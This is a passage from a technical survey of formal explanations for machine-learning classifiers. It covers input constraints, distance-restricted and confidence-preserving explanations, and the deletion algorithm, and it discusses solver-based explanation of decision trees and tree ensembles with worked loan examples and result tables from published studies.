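They then computed smallest explanations with and without the rules, for three kinds of model: decision lists (if-then rules that the model tries in order), boosted trees, and binarized neural networks, whose weights take only two values. The average number of features fell in every case they list:

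| Data set | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| COMPAS | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| Lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

The same rules also change how many heuristic explanations count as correct. Only 7% of the Anchors explanations for binarized networks were correct when every combination of values counted, but 70% were correct when Yu and colleagues allowed only inputs that satisfied the extracted rules. For LIME the figure rose from 8% to 48%, and for SHAP from 59% to 95%. The test was lenient for SHAP and LIME, because the researchers counted every feature whose score supported the prediction, and large sets are more likely to be sufficient. Most of the correct explanations from all three tools contained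 unnecessary features. Even so, many of the counterexamples that refute heuristic explanations appear to be inputs that never occur.

These numbers support a serious objection to unrestricted guarantees. A model isn't trained on impossible inputs, so its predictions for them are more or less arbitrary. An unrestricted guarantee has to hold for those inputs too, which makes the explanation longer by adding features that reflect how the model handles nonsense. A condition on every input involves no probability distribution, so Yu and colleagues are not quite right to say that formal methods assume independent and uniformly distributed features. But the condition does treat every combination of feature values as possible, and that is enough for the objection to hold.

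However, a constraint is an assumption, and if it is false, the proof guarantees nothing about the inputs that violate it. Suppose the bank's check fails and it records an income for an applicant with arrears. The rule declines her, even though the bank has been telling people that an income was enough for approval. The unrestricted explanation {A, I} stays correct even for corrupted records, fraud and inputs that an attacker has constructed, which may be the inputs that matter most in a safety review.

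This problem especially affects extracted rules. On average, they held for more than 99% of the inputs in the test data. But if a data set has 2,000 rules and each fails for 0.9% of new inputs, a new input will violate an average of 18. The practical risk is smaller than it appears, because the failures may be concentrated in a few unusual inputs and most rules have no bearing on a given explanation. Still, the accuracy of individual rules isn't enough to determine how often an explanation that uses several of them will fail.

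Yu and colleagues sensibly remedy this by reporting the rules that an explanation depends on. Their program first checks whether the explanation holds without any rules. If it doesn't, the program removes the rules one at a time and puts a rule back only when the explanation fails without it. For the loan applicant, it would return {I} together with the rule "income implies no arrears". The reader can then dispute that rule, and a program can test each new application against it before anyone reuses the explanation. A rule such as "exactly one month" hardly needs reporting, because it can fail only if the software breaks, but "income implies no arrears" is a claim about the bank's procedures.

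Constraints have the opposite effect on contrastive sets, the sets of features that can alter the class when only they change. Without constraints, the applicant with all four features could lose her loan through a change in A alone. If income implies no arrears, that change would produce an impossible application, so A and I have to change together. In the census data, constraints raised the average size of a smallest contrastive set for boosted trees from 1.10 to 2.13. The larger sets are more useful because an applicant can't follow advice to change one feature if it can't change without another.

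### When a constraint brings in an irrelevant feature

A true constraint can also make an explanation misleading. Suppose a cruder bank rule approves everyone without arrears and ignores income, savings and guarantors. If the constraint is that no one with an income has arrears, {I} is a minimal explanation for approving an applicant with an income, although the rule never uses income. The proof is valid, but the applicant will conclude that the bank considered her income.

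Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous and show that a single prediction can have exponentially many. Their classifier outputs the value of the last of n yes/no features, and a constraint makes that feature true exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others are true. When all features are true, the obvious explanation is the last feature. But with 21 features, any ten of the other twenty also guarantee the prediction, which gives another 184,756 minimal explanations, none of which includes the only feature the classifier uses.

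They propose to compare explanations by coverage, meaning the set of possible inputs that share the fixed values. A coverage-based explanation is a sufficient set for which no other sufficient set covers all the same possible inputs and more besides. For the cruder bank rule, {A} covers every applicant without arrears and {I} covers only some of them, so {I} drops out. Two stricter definitions then remove unnecessary features and keep only one explanation from each group with identical coverage. For the applicant with all four features, the definitions give:

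| Definition | Rule that uses only A | Loan rule |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, no constraint | {A} | {A, I}; {A, S, G} |
| Minimal, possible inputs only | {A}; {I} | {I}; {A, S, G} |
| Coverage-based | {A} | {I}; {A, I}; {A, S, G} |
| Minimal coverage-based | {A} | {I}; {A, S, G} |
| Preferred coverage-based | {A} | {I}; {A, S, G} |

For the loan rule, {I} and {A, I} cover the same applications, so coverage does not distinguish between them. The minimal one is {I}, which omits the rule's check for arrears. If two features always agree, coverage cannot even distinguish the feature that the model uses from the one it ignores. These definitions describe which inputs get the same class, so under constraints an explanation can satisfy them without reflecting how the model arrives at that class.

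Gorji and Rubin considered requiring the widest coverage and decided against it, because the requirement can eliminate shorter explanations. For the head-injury patient, it would discard the explanation with three conditions and keep the one with four. Their other example, a decision tree that classifies finished games of tic-tac-toe, shows a drawback of omitting the requirement. In the game they explain, X has filled the top row and O holds the two bottom corners. The tree's classification of the game as a win for X has 8 explanations without constraints, 11 with the constraint that no square can hold both marks, and 46 when the constraints also require that X moves first and the players alternate. One of the 46 consists of three empty squares and an O in the bottom right corner, so it explains X's win without mentioning any of X's marks. It is still correct, because O has not had enough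 moves to win and a board with empty squares is not a draw.

Wide coverage therefore seems the better default for anyone who wants to know which other cases would get the same answer, and short explanations suit a reader with little time. Restricting the check to possible inputs takes little extra computation, because the constraints are added to the formula given to the solver. But to confirm that an explanation has the widest coverage, a program also has to rule out every competing set, and Cooper and Amgoud show that this makes finding an explanation much harder.

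### Covering only nearby inputs

A user can also restrict the guarantee by distance. A distance-restricted explanation is a minimal set X that satisfies the condition

for every x in F with ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

where ‖x − v‖ is the distance between x and the explained input v, and ε is a limit that the user chooses. Researchers turned to this version mainly because of the slow progress on neural networks.

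The definition connects explanations with adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ only slightly from a given input but get a different class. If no adversarial example exists within ε, the class stays the same with every feature free, so the empty set is sufficient. If some exist, each must differ from v in at least one feature that the explanation fixes, or it would be a counterexample. A distance-restricted explanation is therefore a minimal set of features that, when fixed, rules out every adversarial example within ε. Marques-Silva describes the two subjects as tightly related. In practice, tools that search for adversarial examples can also check explanations.

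In the loan example, the minimal explanations depend on ε. Distance here is the number of features that differ. For the applicant with all four features and ε = 1, the guarantee covers only four other applications, each with one feature changed. The rule declines only the one with arrears, so a clean record is enough for approval within this range, and {A} is the only minimal explanation. With ε = 2, a clean record is no longer enough, because the rule also declines an applicant who has lost both income and savings, and one who has lost both income and guarantor. The minimal explanations are then {A, I} and {A, S, G}, the same as for the whole input space.

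The choice of distance, called the norm, matters as much. The maximum norm measures the largest change in any one feature. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, all sixteen applications are within distance 1 of the explained one under this norm, so the answer at ε = 1 is already {A, I} or {A, S, G}. For images, the maximum norm lets every pixel change a little at once. If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit changes by 0.01, the new image is at distance 0.01 in the maximum norm, 0.28 in the ordinary Euclidean norm, and 7.84 in the norm that adds up the changes. An ε is therefore meaningless without a norm. In a table with age in years and income in euros, it also needs a scale for each column, because a distance of 5 would allow a large change in age but a trivial one in income.

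A set that is sufficient for one value of ε is also sufficient for every smaller value under the same norm, so the size of an explanation depends on ε. Suppose two networks classify the same image correctly, and a verifier finds an explanation with no pixels for one and 300 pixels for the other. The first network is robust at this ε, meaning that no change within ε affects its class, and the second isn't. The empty explanation doesn't show that the first network uses simpler reasons or ignores the image. With a larger ε, that network might need more pixels than the other.

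A distance-restricted guarantee is most useful when the concern is small deviations, such as camera noise or measurement error. It is poorly suited to questions about how the model treats other people, because another applicant's record is rarely a slight variation of one's own. A user who wants to exclude impossible inputs still needs constraints, since an input can be impossible even when it is very close to the explained one. The same check can impose both restrictions. Weighting inputs by how likely they are requires a probability distribution, and it changes the guarantee from a certainty to a probability.

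### Exact values, ranges and internal features

Fixing a feature at its exact value is the only option for yes/no features, but it is often needlessly narrow for numerical ones. If an applicant earns 4,127 a month, an explanation that fixes her income at 4,127 applies only to people with exactly that income, although the lender may accept anything above 3,000. An explanation can instead replace xᵢ = vᵢ with xᵢ ∈ Eᵢ, where Eᵢ is a set or range of values that includes vᵢ. The proof then has to cover every value in Eᵢ.

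Izza and colleagues studied such widened conditions in 2024 under the name "inflated explanations". A natural way to compute one is to start from an ordinary minimal explanation and widen one feature at a time, as far as possible without changing the predicted class. The result depends on which feature is widened first. Suppose a lender approves an applicant when her income and savings, both in thousands, add up to at least 5, and each can be anything from 0 to 10. For an applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 3, the only minimal explanation with exact values fixes both. Widening income first gives "income at least 2 and savings at least 3", while widening savings first gives "income at least 4 and savings at least 1". Both are correct, but each covers some cases that the other doesn't.

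A most general explanation avoids this arbitrariness by covering as much of the input space as possible. The condition "income at least a and savings at least 5 − a" covers an area of (10 − a)(5 + a) out of 100. This is largest at a = 2.5, where it is 56.25, compared with 56 and 54 for the two explanations above. So the most general explanation is "income at least 2.5 and savings at least 2.5", which neither order of widening finds. According to Marques-Silva, MaxSAT solvers, which try to satisfy as many conditions as possible, have computed most general explanations successfully. However, an explanation that covers slightly less area may apply to many more real applicants.

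For images, an explanation that uses ranges is still expressed in pixels, which few people can interpret. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) instead explains a prediction in terms of the model's internal representation. It studies prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are stored parts of training images. The network scores each prototype by its best match anywhere in the image and computes the class from a weighted sum of these scores. It displays the highest-scoring prototypes as an explanation. Designers often present such networks as interpretable by construction.

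Soria and colleagues show with a small example that this display can mislead. The network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes, whose weights are:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, image 1 | Score, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
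| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for the class** | | | emperor 47, royal 115 | emperor 137, royal 115 |

In both images the royal beak has the highest score, 8, so a network that displays one prototype gives the same explanation for both. Yet it classifies the first bird as a royal penguin and the second as an emperor penguin.

Abductive latent explanations repair this by applying the sufficiency condition to the internal scores. Such an explanation is a set of facts about the internal representation that guarantees the same class for every input that shares them. In one version, the program adds prototypes from the highest score down until the class is certain, since no remaining prototype can score higher than the last one added. For the first penguin, two prototypes are enough. The royal beak scores 8 and the neck patch 3, so each of the other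 three prototypes must score between 0 and 3. Even in the worst case, the royal class gets 95 points and the emperor class 81. This takes only arithmetic, so it needs no solver.

Soria and colleagues trained networks on seven data sets, and the average explanation needed fewer than ten prototypes only for MNIST. It needed about 25 for photographs of cars, 239 for birds and 897 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They conclude that nearly all the original explanations of these networks are misleading, and that the networks are less interpretable than their designers have claimed. The first conclusion is fair if readers take the displayed prototypes to be sufficient. However, the lists may be longer than the guarantee requires, because the method checks every combination of scores within its bounds, including combinations that no image could produce. The objection about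 impossible inputs therefore also applies to scores inside the model. Explanations were also much longer for misclassified images, averaging 141 prototypes for cars compared with 12 for correctly classified ones, so an unusually long list may be a sign that the prediction is wrong.

### What has to stay the same

A model that predicts a number has no class to preserve. The usual adaptation is to require that the output stay within a tolerance t of the original prediction:

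for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then |f(x) − f(v)| ≤ t

where f is the model. Suppose a model values a house at 200,000, plus 50,000 if it is in the city centre, 10,000 if it has a garage and 2,000 if it has a new boiler. For a house with all three, it predicts 262,000. With a tolerance of 5,000, the explanation consists of the location and the garage. With a tolerance of 15,000, the location alone is enough, because losing the garage and the boiler lowers the price by only 12,000. With no tolerance the explanation needs all three features, and with a tolerance of 62,000 it needs none. The person who requests the explanation has to decide which price difference matters, and no property of the model can settle that.

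Classifiers raise a similar question, because most of them compute a confidence along with the class. An explanation that guarantees only the class can cover inputs that the model barely assigns to that class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) measures how often this happens in boosted trees with two classes. Such a model predicts the positive class if the total score of its trees is at least zero, and it converts this score into a confidence between 0 and 1. The paper defines the minimum confidence threshold of an explanation as the score closest to zero among all inputs that share the feature values the explanation fixes.

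They illustrate this with two trees that separate the iris species setosa, the negative class, from other irises. For one flower, fixing the petal width guarantees the class. The second tree then always outputs −2, but the first outputs −3 or −1, depending on the petal length. The total is −5 or −3, which corresponds to a confidence in setosa of 99.3% or 95.3%. The explanation therefore guarantees only that the confidence is at least 95.3%, even when the model's confidence for the flower is 99.3%.

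To compute this number, the solver searches for the worst score instead of any counterexample. A user can also set a required confidence in advance. The program then frees features one at a time and keeps each one free only if the worst score still meets the requirement. Fixing more features can never make the worst score worse, so checking minimality still only requires testing the removal of single features. The requirement cannot exceed the model's confidence in the explained input, since that input always satisfies its own explanation.

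Chagas and colleagues tested this on four public data sets, with 100 predictions per class. They compared ordinary minimal explanations with explanations whose worst score had to be at least 25%, 50% or 75% of the original score. The averages for the positive class were:

| Data set (features) | Confidence in the explained input | Ordinary: guaranteed confidence, size | 50%: guaranteed confidence, size | 75%: guaranteed confidence, size |
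|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (10) | 0.84 | 0.59, 3.52 | 0.77, 4.38 | 0.81, 5.29 |
| Adult (14) | 0.87 | 0.58, 4.86 | 0.79, 5.60 | 0.84, 6.69 |
| Mushroom (22) | 0.99 | 0.62, 3.30 | 0.97, 6.03 | 0.99, 8.03 |
| Spambase (57) | 0.92 | 0.52, 13.25 | 0.83, 17.45 | 0.89, 19.12 |

Ordinary explanations usually guaranteed little more than the predicted class. For emails in Spambase, the model's average confidence was 0.92, but the explanations also covered inputs for which its confidence was only 0.52. The pattern was the same for the negative class, except on Mushroom, where ordinary explanations guaranteed a confidence of 0.83 on average.

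Chagas and colleagues describe the extra length as modest because they measure it against the total number of features. By that measure, the explanations for Spambase grew by about 10%. Measured against the ordinary explanations, they grew by 44%, and those for Mushroom more than doubled. For between 1% and 34% of predictions, depending on the data set and class, the program found an explanation of the same size with a higher guaranteed confidence. The explanations with the stronger guarantee often use different features from the ordinary ones. For one person in the Adult data, five features guaranteed a confidence of 0.51, while a set of six that shared three of those features guaranteed 0.89.

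A guarantee for the class alone is too weak for someone who will act on the model's confidence, and the stronger version is practical to compute for boosted trees of this size. But the model's confidence may be badly calibrated, so a guaranteed 0.89 does not mean that the prediction is right 89% of the time. The worst case is also taken over the whole input space. Some of the inputs that lower the guaranteed confidence to 0.52 may be emails that nobody could write, and with constraints that exclude them, the same explanations might guarantee considerably higher confidence.

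## Computing explanations for trees, linear models and tree ensembles

Once the user has decided what the guarantee should cover, a program has to find a small set of features that meets it. The search takes only a few lines of code and is the same for almost every kind of model, but the sufficiency check it runs at each step differs. For a linear model the check is a sum, for a decision tree it is a walk through the branches, and for an ensemble of a hundred trees it usually requires a solver.

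### Freeing one feature at a time

The usual search is the deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the explained input, and put the features in some order.
2. Free the next feature in the order.
3. Check whether the features that are still fixed form a sufficient set. If they do, leave the new feature free. If they don't, fix it again.
4. Go back to step 2 until every feature has had its turn. The features that are still fixed are the explanation.

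For the loan applicant with all four features, two different orders give two different explanations:

| Turn | Order A, I, S, G | Order A, S, G, I |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free A: {I, S, G} is not sufficient, so fix A again | Free A: {I, S, G} is not sufficient, so fix A again |
| 2 | Free I: {A, S, G} is sufficient | Free S: {A, I, G} is sufficient |
| 3 | Free S: {A, G} is not sufficient, so fix S again | Free G: {A, I} is sufficient |
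| 4 | Free G: {A, S} is not sufficient, so fix G again | Free I: {A} is not sufficient, so fix I again |
| Result | {A, S, G} | {A, I} |

A feature that the algorithm fixed again early on can't become unnecessary after it frees others. Suppose the algorithm returns a set X, and X without some feature i is still sufficient. When the algorithm tested i, every other feature in X was still fixed, because the algorithm never fixes a feature again after leaving it free. The set it checked therefore contained all of X except i. Any set that contains a sufficient set is sufficient, so the check would have succeeded and the algorithm would have left i free. But i is in X, so no single feature of X can be dropped, which is enough to make X minimal. X is also sufficient, because the algorithm leaves a feature free only after confirming that the features still fixed are sufficient.

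The order in which features are checked determines which minimal explanation results. The first feature stays fixed only if changing it alone can alter the class, in which case it belongs to every minimal explanation. Later features are harder to free because the check must also allow for changes in the features already freed. A user who would rather not see a feature in the explanation can therefore put it early in the order. Every minimal explanation can be produced by some order, such as one that starts with all the features outside it. A single run does not show whether its result is also a smallest explanation, and finding a smallest one is much harder for most models.

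The algorithm is much older than explainable AI. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, trace it to a 1991 method for finding which constraints make a linear program unsolvable, and mention a claim that it is already implicit in John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* of 1843. Finding a minimal explanation corresponds exactly to finding a minimal set of conflicting constraints. The statements "feature i has value vᵢ" contradict the statement "the model gives another class", and a minimal explanation is a minimal set of those feature statements that still contradicts it. Programs that explain predictions can therefore reuse decades of work on locating contradictions.

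The same algorithm finds a minimal contrastive set if the check is reversed. It starts with every feature free and goes through them one at a time, fixing each one only if the class can still change afterward. For the same applicant and the order A, I, S, G, it returns {I, G}, which means the bank declines her if she loses both her income and her guarantor.

### Linear and monotone models

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose four yes/no features have the weights 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the model approves an application if the total is at least 5.5. An applicant with all four features scores 11, so she can lose up to 5.5 points, called her slack, and still be approved.

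Freeing a feature can lower her score by at most its weight, and the losses add up because no feature affects what another contributes. A set of freed features is safe exactly when its maximum total loss is no greater than the slack. Freeing the features with weights 1 and 2 loses at most 3 points, which is within the slack. Also freeing the feature with weight 3 would raise the maximum loss to 6, and freeing the one with weight 5 instead would raise it to 8, both of which exceed the slack. The features with weights 5 and 3 therefore form a minimal explanation.

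For a linear model, the deletion algorithm returns a smallest explanation if it tries features from the smallest loss to the largest, because this order frees as many features as possible. In the opposite order, it tries the feature with weight 5 first and frees it, since its loss fits within the slack. The remaining slack is too small to free any other feature, so the result is a minimal explanation with three features instead of two.

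For a numerical feature, the largest possible loss depends on its value and range as well as its weight. With a positive weight wᵢ, the loss is wᵢ(vᵢ − lᵢ), where lᵢ is the lowest permitted value. With a negative weight, it is |wᵢ|(uᵢ − vᵢ), where uᵢ is the highest. Freeing a feature that is already at its least favourable value causes no loss, however large its weight, so no minimal explanation contains it. If the range has no limit in the unfavourable direction, the feature must stay fixed, which is one more reason to set realistic ranges before computing an explanation.

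The same arithmetic explains a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies one probability per feature for each class. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each feature again makes a separate contribution. According to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, naive Bayes was the first family of models for which researchers found a polynomial-time algorithm for minimal explanations. A program can also list all the explanations of a prediction, taking polynomial time between one and the next.

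In a monotone model, which doesn't have to be a sum, raising a feature never lowers the predicted class. To check a set of fixed features, we evaluate the model twice, once with all the freed features at their lowest values and once with all of them at their highest. If both results are the explained class, every input in between gets that class too. With only two classes, one evaluation is enough, as it was for the loan rule.

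With more than two classes, both the lowest and the highest possible totals must be checked. Suppose a lender adds income and savings, each between 0 and 10 thousand, and grants no loan below 5, a small loan from 5 to 12 and a large loan above 12. An applicant with an income of 6 and savings of 3 gets a small loan. With no savings, her total would be 6 and she would still get a small loan, but with savings of 10, it would be 16 and she would get a large one. Her savings therefore belong in the explanation.

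If a model is monotone, two queries are enough to prove that a set of features is sufficient. Some training methods enforce monotonicity. If tests are the only evidence for it, the two queries don't prove that the set is sufficient.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list further models with polynomial-time explanations, including decision graphs, in which branches can merge again, and certain restricted logical circuits.

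### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a class. One tree for the loan rule first tests A, declines everyone with arrears, and then tests S. For applicants without savings, the decision depends on I. For the others, the tree tests G, approves everyone who has a guarantor, and tests I for the rest.

To check whether a set of features is sufficient, a program starts at the top of the tree and follows the branch for the applicant's own value at each fixed feature, and every branch at each free feature. If it reaches a leaf of another class, the conditions on that path describe a counterexample. Otherwise, the set is sufficient. For an applicant with a clean record and an income but no savings or guarantor, if only A and I are fixed, the program follows both branches at S and G. Every leaf it reaches is an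 approval, so A and I are sufficient. Each check visits each node at most once, so running one check per feature on a tree with 1,000 nodes and 50 features takes at most 50,000 steps.

Numerical features need extra care because one path can test the same feature several times. The program must track which values are still possible and skip any branch that contradicts them. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) points out that some published trees contain paths that no input can follow. A program that treats the leaf of such a path as reachable will report a counterexample that doesn't exist.

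A program can also collect all the obstacles in advance, as with the bank's sample of past applications. For each leaf that predicts another class, it lists the features on which the explained input departs from the path to that leaf. The tree for the loan rule has three leaves that predict a decline, and for the applicant with all four features their lists are {A}, {I, S} and {I, G}. The minimal sets that contain at least one feature from every list are {A, I} and {A, S, G}. Both sets are sufficient for the model itself, because the leaves of a tree cover the whole input space, unlike a sample.

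### Why a path is often longer than necessary

Most people who read a decision tree take the path as the explanation: the model approved her because she has no arrears, no savings and an income. The path is always a sufficient set, but often not a minimal one. The tree for the loan rule has six paths:

| Path | Decision | Conditions that are enough | Redundant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A=0 | decline | A=0 | none |
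| A=1, S=0, I=1 | approve | A=1, I=1 | S |
| A=1, S=0, I=0 | decline | S=0, I=0 | A |
| A=1, S=1, G=1 | approve | A=1, S=1, G=1 | none |
| A=1, S=1, G=0, I=1 | approve | A=1, I=1 | S, G |
| A=1, S=1, G=0, I=0 | decline | G=0, I=0 | A, S |

On the second path, the lack of savings appears to be one of the reasons for the approval, which is absurd. It is on the path only because the tree tests savings before income. The same tree has to handle all applicants, and for many of them, some of the tests on their path don't affect the decision.

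A better tree would not solve the problem, because every tree for the loan rule has at least one redundant path. An applicant with only a clean record and an income has one minimal explanation, {A, I}, so a path without redundancy would have to test exactly those two features for her. Similarly, an applicant with a clean record, savings and a guarantor but no income would need a path that tests exactly A, S and G. An applicant with all four features would then follow both paths, which is impossible because every input follows exactly one path in a tree.

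The redundancy can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a rule accepts an application if it includes at least one of twenty documents. Any tree for this rule must check for all twenty before rejecting an application, so it has a path on which all twenty are missing. An application with only the last document on that path goes through the same checks and is accepted at the end. Its path has twenty conditions, but the presence of that last document is enough to guarantee acceptance. Izza and colleagues prove the general result, and also that only a very restricted class of functions has trees with no redundancy.

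Even trees that an algorithm has optimised to be small and accurate can have paths with redundant conditions. One such tree, for tic-tac-toe positions, has a path with five conditions: X holds the top right and bottom right corners but not the centre or either of the other corners. The two corners that X holds are enough to determine the tree's answer, so the other three conditions are redundant.

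Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that often more than 80% of the paths in a tree contain at least one redundant condition. The figure comes from experiments in 2020 on trees built by state-of-the-art learning programs. It is a share of paths, not predictions, so a path that two people follow counts as much as one that thousands follow. The 2022 study by Izza and colleagues covered a wide range of data sets, several learning programs and many trees from textbooks and research papers, and found redundancy almost everywhere.

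Removing the redundant conditions takes negligible time. The program runs the deletion algorithm on the features that the path tests, with all other features free. The result can keep the conditions from the path, such as "age under 30", instead of the applicant's exact values, and then it holds for everyone who follows the path. However, starting from the path can miss shorter explanations. The applicant with all four features follows the path A=1, S=1, G=1, which has no redundancy. Her shorter explanation {A, I} depends on her income, which the tree does not test on that path.

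### What redundancy means for interpretable models

Decision trees are the standard example of an interpretable model, which people can supposedly follow without help. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to use such models for high-stakes decisions and to stop explaining black boxes. She argued that a separate method for explaining a complex model can misrepresent it, whereas an interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes. She also disputed that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least for data whose features have a clear meaning. The high failure rates of LIME, SHAP and Anchors in solver tests support her criticism of separate explanation methods.

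Path redundancy is an objection to her alternative. Izza and colleagues measure interpretability by the length of explanations, so they consider a path with twenty conditions a bad explanation when one condition would be enough. They argue that in medicine, the unnecessary conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter for the diagnosis. Marques-Silva goes further in his 2026 overview and calls the proposals to use interpretable models "largely discredited".

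This objection goes too far. A redundant path is longer than it needs to be, but its conditions are true of the input and guarantee the class, which is more than most Anchors rules achieved. A program can also shorten any path in polynomial time, while for forests and neural networks even checking a proposed explanation is hard in general. The objection does show that a reader may need computation to get a good explanation from a tree. But exact explanations are easy to compute for trees, which is a strong reason to choose one if it is accurate enough. Rudin's proposal also includes other simple models, such as scoring systems that add up a few whole-number points, and results about paths don't apply to those.

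In 2025 Rudin, Hayden McTavish and others addressed a related weakness of trees, that many different trees can make exactly the same predictions. A second tree for the loan rule could test income directly after arrears. The applicant with all four features would then follow the path A=1, I=1 instead of A=1, S=1, G=1, so readers of the two trees would give her different reasons for the same decision. McTavish and colleagues replace the tree with a logical formula that depends only on the tree's predictions. For the loan rule, this could be "A and I, or A, S and G".

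Marques-Silva cites their paper among the works that discredit interpretable models, and in a footnote as an example of highly inefficient solutions for trees. It is odd to cite the paper as discrediting interpretable models, since it tries to make trees more useful. The criticism of inefficiency is fair if the aim is to explain one prediction, because a formula for the whole tree can be exponentially larger than the tree. But a formula for the whole model also has other uses, such as making predictions when some of a person's data are missing.

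### Why ensembles are harder

A single tree is often less accurate than a combination of many. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data. In the original version, each tree casts one vote for a class. In scikit-learn, a popular Python library, each leaf instead holds a probability for every class, and the forest averages these probabilities across trees. Boosting trains trees one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it. When there are several classes, each tree adds a positive or negative number to the score of one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total.

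In an ensemble, checking each tree separately is not enough to determine whether a set of features is sufficient, because a counterexample must be a single input that follows a path in every tree at once. Suppose one tree gives an applicant a point if she has savings and another gives her a point if she doesn't, so her total is always 1. Adding up the worst leaf of each tree gives 0, which could wrongly suggest that a change in her savings might lose her the loan.

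Such a bound is safe but can be far too pessimistic. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, describe a 2023 method that uses the bound to free features of boosted trees without a solver. The method runs in polynomial time, but its result may be far from minimal, and in the worst case it frees nothing. They recommend running it before the exact search, which typically saves a few seconds.

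For the exact check, no polynomial-time method is likely to exist. Izza and colleagues prove this with a construction that turns any rule of the form "at least one of n conditions holds" into a random forest. It has one tree per condition, which votes yes if the condition holds, and n − 1 further trees that always vote yes. One satisfied condition is then enough for a majority. The loan rule becomes a forest of three trees:

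- Tree 1 votes to approve if A and I hold.
- Tree 2 votes to approve if A, S and G hold.
- Tree 3 always votes to approve.

Explaining forests is therefore at least as hard as explaining rules of this form, which was already known to be hard. Deciding whether a set of features is a minimal explanation combines a co-NP question (is the set sufficient?) with an NP question (is every feature in it needed?). The same result holds for boosted trees and forests that average probabilities.

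### Turning an ensemble into constraints

Solvers can handle many of these ensembles anyway. The program first replaces the values of each numerical feature with intervals. Izza and colleagues use a small set of boosted trees that classify irises as setosa, versicolor or virginica, and compare petal length with the thresholds 2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85 cm. No tree can distinguish between two values in the same interval, so the solver needs only one yes/no variable per threshold, plus rules stating that a petal shorter than one threshold is also shorter than the next. An explanation that fixes petal length at 1.4 cm therefore holds for every length below 2.45 cm.

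Next, the program writes each path as an implication: if all the conditions on the path hold, the tree ends in the leaf at the end of that path. It adds the rule that each tree ends in exactly one leaf. It then fixes the features in the candidate set and requires another class to win. The three main encodings differ in how they express this last requirement.

The SAT encoding suits forests in which each tree has one vote, because it only has to count votes. The loan forest declines an application when at least two of its three trees vote to decline. To check {A, S}, the solver looks for an application with A and S true that the forest declines. It finds one with I and G false, so {A, S} is not sufficient. When A and I are true, trees 1 and 3 always vote to approve, so {A, I} is sufficient. In a real forest with 100 trees, the program expresses the count as a circuit that sorts the votes.

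An SMT encoding gives each tree a numerical variable for its contribution, and the solver handles the sums directly. This also works for boosted trees and averaged probabilities, but it turned out to be slow.

The MaxSAT encoding turns the check into an optimisation problem. For each rival class, the solver holds the fixed features at their values and searches for the input that maximises the rival's score minus the predicted class's score, as computed by the trees. If the maximum is negative for every rival, the set of fixed features is sufficient. For example, the model classifies an iris with a petal length of 1.4 cm as setosa. With only the petal length fixed, setosa always scores 0.723 and versicolor scores at most 0.641, so versicolor's maximum difference is −0.082. Virginica's is much lower. The petal length alone is therefore sufficient. It is also necessary, because changing it to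 4 cm while keeping the other measurements lowers setosa's score to −0.415, and versicolor wins with −0.067.

The solver rarely has to find the exact maximum. It can stop as soon as it finds a rival class that can match the predicted class's score, or proves that none can. It can also reuse results from earlier checks, because only the set of fixed features changes during a run of the deletion algorithm. Izza and colleagues found that this reuse made the search faster for 98.6% of the boosted-tree predictions they tested, by a factor of 2.6 on average.

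### Sizes and running times

The first results for the SAT encoding date from 2021, when Izza and Marques-Silva explained forests of 100 trees with one vote each, trained on 31 public data sets. Izza and colleagues include these results in their 2026 paper and add new ones for contrastive sets. These are the averages for some of the data sets:

| Data set (features, classes) | Variables, clauses | Minimal explanation: size, time | Contrastive set: size, time |
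|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4, 3) | 16,346; 25,603 | 2.0, 0.03 s | 1.3, 0.13 s |
| Spambase (57, 2) | 13,055; 28,284 | 18.2, 0.11 s | 3.8, 0.21 s |
| Sonar (60, 2) | 9,938; 20,537 | 36.0, 0.09 s | 7.0, 0.15 s |
| Texture (40, 11) | 34,293; 64,187 | 23.2, 0.93 s | 3.0, 0.66 s |
| Vowel (13, 11) | 44,523; 88,696 | 8.1, 1.15 s | 2.1, 0.87 s |
| Karhunen (64, 10) | 36,708; 70,224 | 35.2, 2.78 s | 10.6, 0.87 s |

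Computing a minimal explanation took more than a second on average for only two of the 31 data sets, Vowel and Karhunen. More classes tend to make the check slower, because there are more other classes to rule out. The size of an explanation is a bigger problem than speed. An explanation with 36 of 60 features takes a tenth of a second to compute, but few people will understand it.

*Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) introduced the MaxSAT optimisation approach for boosted trees. The approach took 3.2 seconds per explanation on average and 42 seconds at most, while the SMT encoding took 16.7 seconds on average and almost 25 minutes at most. The gap was widest for the hardest models, even though the MaxSAT approach used much larger formulas and many more solver calls.

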